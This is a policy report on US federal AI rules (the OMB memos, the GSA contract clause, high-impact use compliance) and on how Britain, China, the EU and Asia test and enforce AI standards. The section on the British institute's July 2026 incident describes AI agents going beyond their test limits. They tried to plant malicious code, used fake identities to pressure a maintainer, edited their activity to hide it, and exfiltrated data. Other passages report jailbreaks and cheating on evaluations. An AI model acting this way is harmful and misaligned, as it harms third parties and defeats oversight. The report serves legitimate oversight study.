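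People affected by AI lost some protection when M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. The earlier memo required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from AI and, where practicable, to let them opt for a human instead. Neither duty is among the seven minimum practices in M-25-21.

### When a use counts as high-impact

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use in which OMB presumes AI is high-impact, including medical diagnosis, traffic control, the identification of criminal suspects and the detection of benefits fraud. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official.

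Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples wants to buy a model that scores each claim for signs of fraud. The office would hold payment on any claim with a high score until a caseworker had reviewed it. Because the score alone stops the payment, an official would have a weak argument that the caseworker makes the real decision and the score isn't a principal basis for it. The argument would be stronger if the score were one of ten things a caseworker considered before acting.

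Critics of the definition think many agencies will settle such cases in their own favor. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. Her test would cover more systems, including some trivial ones, but officials would be more likely to agree on the answer.

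### The fraud model, step by step

The first of the seven practices is testing before deployment. The office receives 100,000 claims a month, of which 1% are fraudulent. Suppose the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones:

- fraudulent claims flagged: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800
- honest claims flagged: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

The vendor could truthfully advertise the model as about 98% accurate, even though 71% of the people whose payments it stopped would be honest. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 99%. OMB wants tests to reflect real-world outcomes, so the office should report these numbers along with accuracy.

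The office can be certain whether a past claim was fraudulent only if it investigated that claim, and it probably investigated the ones that already looked suspicious. To test the model fairly, it would have to investigate a random sample of claims. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 fraudulent ones, enough to measure the 80% detection rate to within about 11 percentage points. OMB also recommends checking that the vendor hasn't trained the model on the test data.

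An impact assessment comes next and must cover the model's purpose, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule for reassessment. If each flagged claim takes an hour to review, the office needs about 17 full-time caseworkers for the 2,780 flags a month. The office should also compare how often the model flags honest claims from different groups. Suppose it flags 10 of 500 honest claims written in English and 25 of 500 submitted through a translator. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 5.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the office needs to find the cause.

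Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so the official could sign for a model whose flags are mostly wrong, as long as the assessment describes the problem.

After launch, the office has to monitor the model. Flagged claims get a review anyway, but the 200 fraudulent claims the model misses each month are among 97,220 unflagged ones. If caseworkers checked 500 of those at random, they would expect to find about one case of fraud. The office would therefore need to combine many months of checks to notice that fraudsters had learned to avoid being flagged.

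The other practices concern people. Caseworkers need training that covers how often the model is wrong, which is about seven flags in ten, or they may treat a flag as proof. OMB requires suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. For example, the office could automatically release a held payment if nobody has reviewed it within five days. Claimants must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and the office can use its existing appeals process. However, a claimant who is never told that a model flagged the claim may not know to challenge the flag. The office must also give staff and the public a way to comment on the system, where appropriate.

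### Deadlines, waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the seven practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

Small, short pilots are exempt from the required practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply those practices where practicable. Agencies must also let people opt in or out when possible, which would ruin a fraud-detection pilot because fraudsters would opt out.

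Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still justified.

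### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to list every high-impact use individually.

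High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% for the safety and rights categories in 2024. Part of the drop comes from a change in what NASA lists. It went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

A better reason for suspicion is that agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but then decided they weren't high-impact. FedScoop reported that many cited the "principal basis" test. Agencies may have been right about most of these uses, but outsiders can't judge from the inventory alone.

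FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline and compared their answers with their published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on compliance for all 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said its one high-impact use complied |
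| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses, but listed no appeal process for either |
| Energy | Relabeled its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet comply |
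| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not respond and had posted no updated inventory |

The duty to stop seems to have had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses. But the agencies that published nothing include the Justice Department and Homeland Security, where a mistake could put someone in custody. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 54% of Justice's listed uses and 36% of Homeland Security's support law enforcement. One of Homeland Security's is Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database.

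The Department of Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown when the deadline passed. The shutdown explains some of the delay, but agencies had known the date for a year and had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

FedScoop found very few waivers in use. One was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department doesn't class as high-impact. The low number offers only limited reassurance, because relabeling a use as not high-impact frees the agency from all seven practices at once and doesn't have to be certified again each year.

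Most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and outside reviewers have found gaps. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report that found the Internal Revenue Service had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses. Friedler also noticed that Veterans Affairs published less about how it managed risks in its 2025 inventory than it had the year before, which leaves veterans with less evidence that the department is careful, though it may be as careful as before.

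### What vendors have to disclose

OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires agencies to bring together legal, technical, purchasing, privacy and civil liberties staff when they plan to buy AI, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. It also covers performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor.

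Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their policies to match. Officials at five agencies told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation were among their main difficulties in buying AI. GAO also found that the agencies it examined weren't systematically collecting lessons from past purchases. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reported GAO's warning that future purchases could "repeat avoidable, and potentially costly, mistakes". For example, one office might buy a vendor's fraud model even though another office has already found that it flags mostly honest people.

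On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which added requirements for large language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

To carry out the order, OMB issued M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

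- its acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, which often includes known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

If an agency thinks the planned use calls for more information, it can ask for details such as the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, or how the vendor uses red-teaming to look for bias. In a test that uses pairs of prompts, for example, a tester might ask a model to write one speech for a tax cut and another against it, then check whether the model refuses either request or adds warnings to only one.

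The contract must make compliance with the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB told agencies to avoid, where practical, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 requires little new testing. Large developers already publish most of the four basic items, so an agency that requests nothing else may learn only what is on the company's website. An article in Lawfare criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to update only "to the extent practicable". Neutrality is also hard to measure because people disagree about which answers are neutral. An agency could check whether a model gets historical dates right more easily than it could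 prove that a summary of the abortion debate was balanced.

### The contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, drafted a standard clause for language models in March 2026, revised it in June after industry objections, and issued the final text at the end of September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a departure from GSA's normal purchasing regulations, and GSA plans to turn it into a formal rule.

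*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards, makes outputs noticeably more biased or reduces performance. If the benefits office used a chatbot under this clause, each such notice would give it a reason to rerun its tests. The clause wouldn't normally cover the fraud model unless that model used a language model to read the claims.

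The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that vendors must report a material violation within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. The clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

GSA eased some of its demands as it revised the clause. The June draft already capped what a contractor would owe for shutting a system down and gave the contractor notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. But GSA strengthened its right of suspension, which in the June draft lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem.

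GSA has reserved the right to test, which is better than reading the vendor's own scores, but it has not promised to do so. An agency with no evaluators will still depend on the vendor.

### National security systems

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding forces. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all seven practices. The Department of War must follow them for its ordinary systems, but it doesn't have to list individual uses in the public inventory.

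In a footnote to M-26-04, OMB pointed to the separate guidelines for national security systems. Its examples include the department's responsible AI strategy and directive on autonomous weapons, along with ethical principles for the intelligence agencies. OMB did not list Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, but the list may not be complete.

The department's current priority is faster AI development across the armed forces, as set out in its January 2026 AI strategy. GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that the department had counted 378 AI uses by February. GAO also reported that the department had been trying to put its responsible AI policy into practice since 2022, but faced problems with staffing and coordination between its offices. GAO recommended clearer roles and regular meetings to settle disputes, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department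 to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate for all 378, but they show that some military systems lack safeguards that a civilian agency would need for a high-impact chatbot.

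### Whether federal contracts raise standards for everyone

Supporters of using contracts this way hope that if the government requires a company to improve its product, the company will improve it for every customer. Agencies mostly buy the same products as everyone else. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the uses in the 2025 inventory. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. Resellers also have to get test information from the original developer, so federal terms can affect companies that never deal with the government directly. Once a developer has written a risk summary for an agency, it can give a hospital the same document with almost no extra work.

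The negotiations over the GSA clause show that companies also influence the government's terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), and GSA then changed several of the terms they disliked. Some of those changes made the clause more sensible. Nvidia argued that duties should depend on who handles the government's data, and there is little reason to impose them on a supplier that never sees any. Even so, the government needs the leading models and only a few companies make them, which limits how hard it can bargain. Anthropic gave up military business rather than accept contract terms it opposed.

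A company can also meet the government's terms without changing what it sells to others. OMB includes custom instructions, which a customer adds to a model's own, among the features that agencies may ask about. A vendor could use them to make a chatbot more neutral for one department and leave the commercial version unchanged. The vendor owes its seven-day warning to the contracting officer, not to the other companies that use the same model.

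The contracts are therefore more likely to spread better documentation than safer models. They have even less influence on the dangers that worry frontier testers, because the duties mostly concern bias, accuracy and data, and a neutral, truthful model can still be very good at hacking into power companies' systems. Agencies could get more out of their purchasing power by publishing their own test results. If the benefits office reported that 71% of a vendor's fraud flags were wrong, state agencies and private insurers could demand a better model without repeating the test.

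## How other governments set and enforce testing standards

Other governments have tried most of the arrangements that Americans argue about. Britain tests frontier models without a statutory basis. China requires companies to complete a safety assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and the European Union can fine developers by law.

### Britain: access without legal power

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It has no statutory right to examine models. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that developers give it access under voluntary agreements, often before release and sometimes with the models' filters switched off.

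The institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. American critics who worry about testers' ties to industry or the White House could raise similar concerns about the British institute's ties to industry and the prime minister. But those ties probably help the institute get access, because companies know its staff, who understand how companies work.

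The UK's AI Security Institute publishes much more about American models than its US counterpart does. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* introduced a public review of two years of testing in December 2025. The institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, Computer Weekly reported. However, over several generations of models, its red team went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request. Models also completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% in earlier tests.

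In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. In July, the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

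The institute doesn't seem to have lost access by publishing its results. In July, months after it published the spring results, it was still testing Anthropic and OpenAI models with their cyber filters off. This is good evidence that a government can report publicly on closed models while relying on their developers' cooperation. But the institute chooses what to publish, so outsiders can't tell how representative the published findings are.

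The institute also can't make a developer fix a flaw or delay a launch. Companies may cooperate partly because they have less to fear from testers who can't block a release. If a large developer refused to take part, the institute could do little except say so publicly.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. The order Trump signed a week later relies on voluntary access, like the British approach, but his administration has not published results as Britain does.

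### A British test that reached real people

A government's own tests can also go wrong. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), testers had been comparing two simulated networks by having agents attack them, in 122 runs with seven models. The institute counted 19 unauthorized actions that agents took against real people and organizations, across ten of those runs.

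The worst of these actions targeted an open-source project, into which an agent tried to slip malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

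Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are only a rough guide to how the models differ, because runs in which agents use each other's accounts aren't independent.

The testers had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, but had not told them to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. The unauthorized activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed for three days because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm and found no evidence of real-world harm.

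Compulsory access would not have prevented any of this, because the institute already had the models. A government that asks for dangerous models with their filters off also needs strict rules for its own testers. The institute has promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it now expects testers to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default.

It also published its account of the failure within weeks and said it planned to have METR conduct an independent review. In October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved this way. As a result, outsiders know more about this one failed British test than about the whole review process under Order 14409.

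### China: pass marks before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They are an agency regulation, like the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. An app that simply calls a model already on file only has to be registered with a local office.

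By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of June, 988 services had completed the filing, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). About two more services a day completed it over the next four months.

The pass marks come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it partly to support the filing process, so a provider has a strong reason to follow it. The main numbers appear in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025):

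| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
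| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable to people and 98% to software |

Providers should update the question banks at least once a month. They also have to assess the model again after an important update.

NIST's guidance contains no passing score, so a Chinese provider has a much clearer idea of what it must achieve. But China's 90% passing score allows 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000, and because it applies to the whole sample, a model could fail completely on some subjects. The Chinese standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the most important risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on each of these risks, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 on each. A chatbot that gave an unsafe answer to every question on three of these risks, but made no other mistakes, would still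 pass with about 92.5%.

The refusal tests are better designed because a provider can't pass them by having its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive. The chatbot would then fail the test of questions it should answer. Those questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

Companies have a lot of influence over the tests. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and a provider can build its own question bank. A provider that writes easy questions can pass more easily, unless the regulator or an outside evaluator checks the model with different ones.

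The tests center on content. Of the 31 risks, eight violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting violence, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include infringing copyright, invading privacy, and giving inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An answer containing attack code might count as illegal content. But the standard doesn't test how well a model can hack or how much it helps someone make a pathogen, so a model as good at attacking networks as Kimi K3 could pass.

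Under the Measures, regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct a problem, and suspend a service if the provider refuses. It is hard to judge how often they use these powers, because the filing notice gives the number of successful filings but not of rejections or penalties. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

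Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier while these rules have been in force. This counts against the claim that any compulsory check before release would cripple an industry. It is much weaker evidence that a security review would not, because a company can check a few thousand chatbot answers fairly easily, whereas measuring hacking ability or biological uplift requires scarce specialists and more time.

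### The European Union: fines under a statute

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit authority over the developers of general-purpose models, so officials don't have to rely on older laws. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and fine their providers up to 3% of yearly sales.

The first cases may concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar breaches by Anthropic's Claude, which reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organization based in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the request as the first test of the Commission's powers.

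Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission's legal case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If the exemption applies, the Commission can impose large fines over models on the market but may be unable to punish some of the year's most serious known failures. Order 14409 has a similar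 gap.

European enforcement is also slow. Even if an investigation opens in December, about five months will have passed since the July breaches, and the Commission will still have to prove a violation. A statute lets officials punish a company that ignores them, but containing an escaped agent within an hour still depends on the people running the test.

### Lighter rules elsewhere in Asia

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, left important details to the executive. The government's draft decree applied the law's safety duties, including risk assessment, to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would not deter a large developer. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties, and the red-teaming guide from its AI Safety Institute is voluntary.

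In March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Startups objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement. Because the requirement was imposed without a new law, the executive could withdraw it just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duty.

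### The international network and its advice

Government testers share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, which has the most detailed pass marks, is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

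The network finished its first guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and builds heavily on NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, so American advice has spread abroad before NIST has finished it. NIST has been open about wanting this kind of influence, saying in February that its testing center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

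*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Its advice on choosing a benchmark and setting test conditions largely follows NIST's. It recommends that people check a sample of the grades if an AI model grades the answers. It also recommends that evaluators record which company hosted the model they tested, because the same model can perform worse on one service than on another.

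Testers may overstate a model's ability if they keep rewording the instructions until it does well, then report its score on the same questions. To avoid this overfitting, the network suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, refining the instructions on 70% to 80% of the benchmark, and reporting only the score on the remaining 20% to 30%.

But a smaller final set makes the score less certain. If the benefits office from the earlier examples kept only 50 of its 200 questions for the final score, and the chatbot still got 80% right, the standard error would double from 2.8 percentage points to about 5.7, so the office might need a larger benchmark. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in the tuning set usually matters more.

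The guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies, and it refers evaluators to other sources for most of the difficulties of testing agents. A government that wanted to require developers to test for dangerous abilities therefore could not simply adopt it as the standard. The guidance could still affect how developers comply with binding rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it, and a developer could cite the network's methods as evidence that its benchmark tests meet those requirements.

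Members have also published their own advice on questions the guidance leaves open. The Canadian institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) argues that evaluators should report enough for readers to understand and trust a result. It recommends explaining a test's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions and details of successful jailbreaks.

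France's institute suggests that evaluators with little money first identify the decision their results could change, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This advice would suit the US center, which has a small budget.

### The main regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Government | Legal base | What triggers testing | Who tests | What becomes public | Penalty |
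|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Order 14409) | Executive order | A developer submits a model that may pass a secret cyber threshold | NSA and other agencies | Neither the framework nor the results | None in the order |
| Britain | No statutory testing power; voluntary agreements | The institute and a developer agree on access | AI Security Institute | Selected findings about named models | None |
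| China | Agency regulation | A public service could shape opinion or mobilize people | The provider or an outside evaluator, before filing with the regulator | The list of filed services | Warning, order to correct, or suspension |
| European Union | Statute | A developer offers a general-purpose model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | No general duty to publish full test results | Up to 3% of yearly sales |
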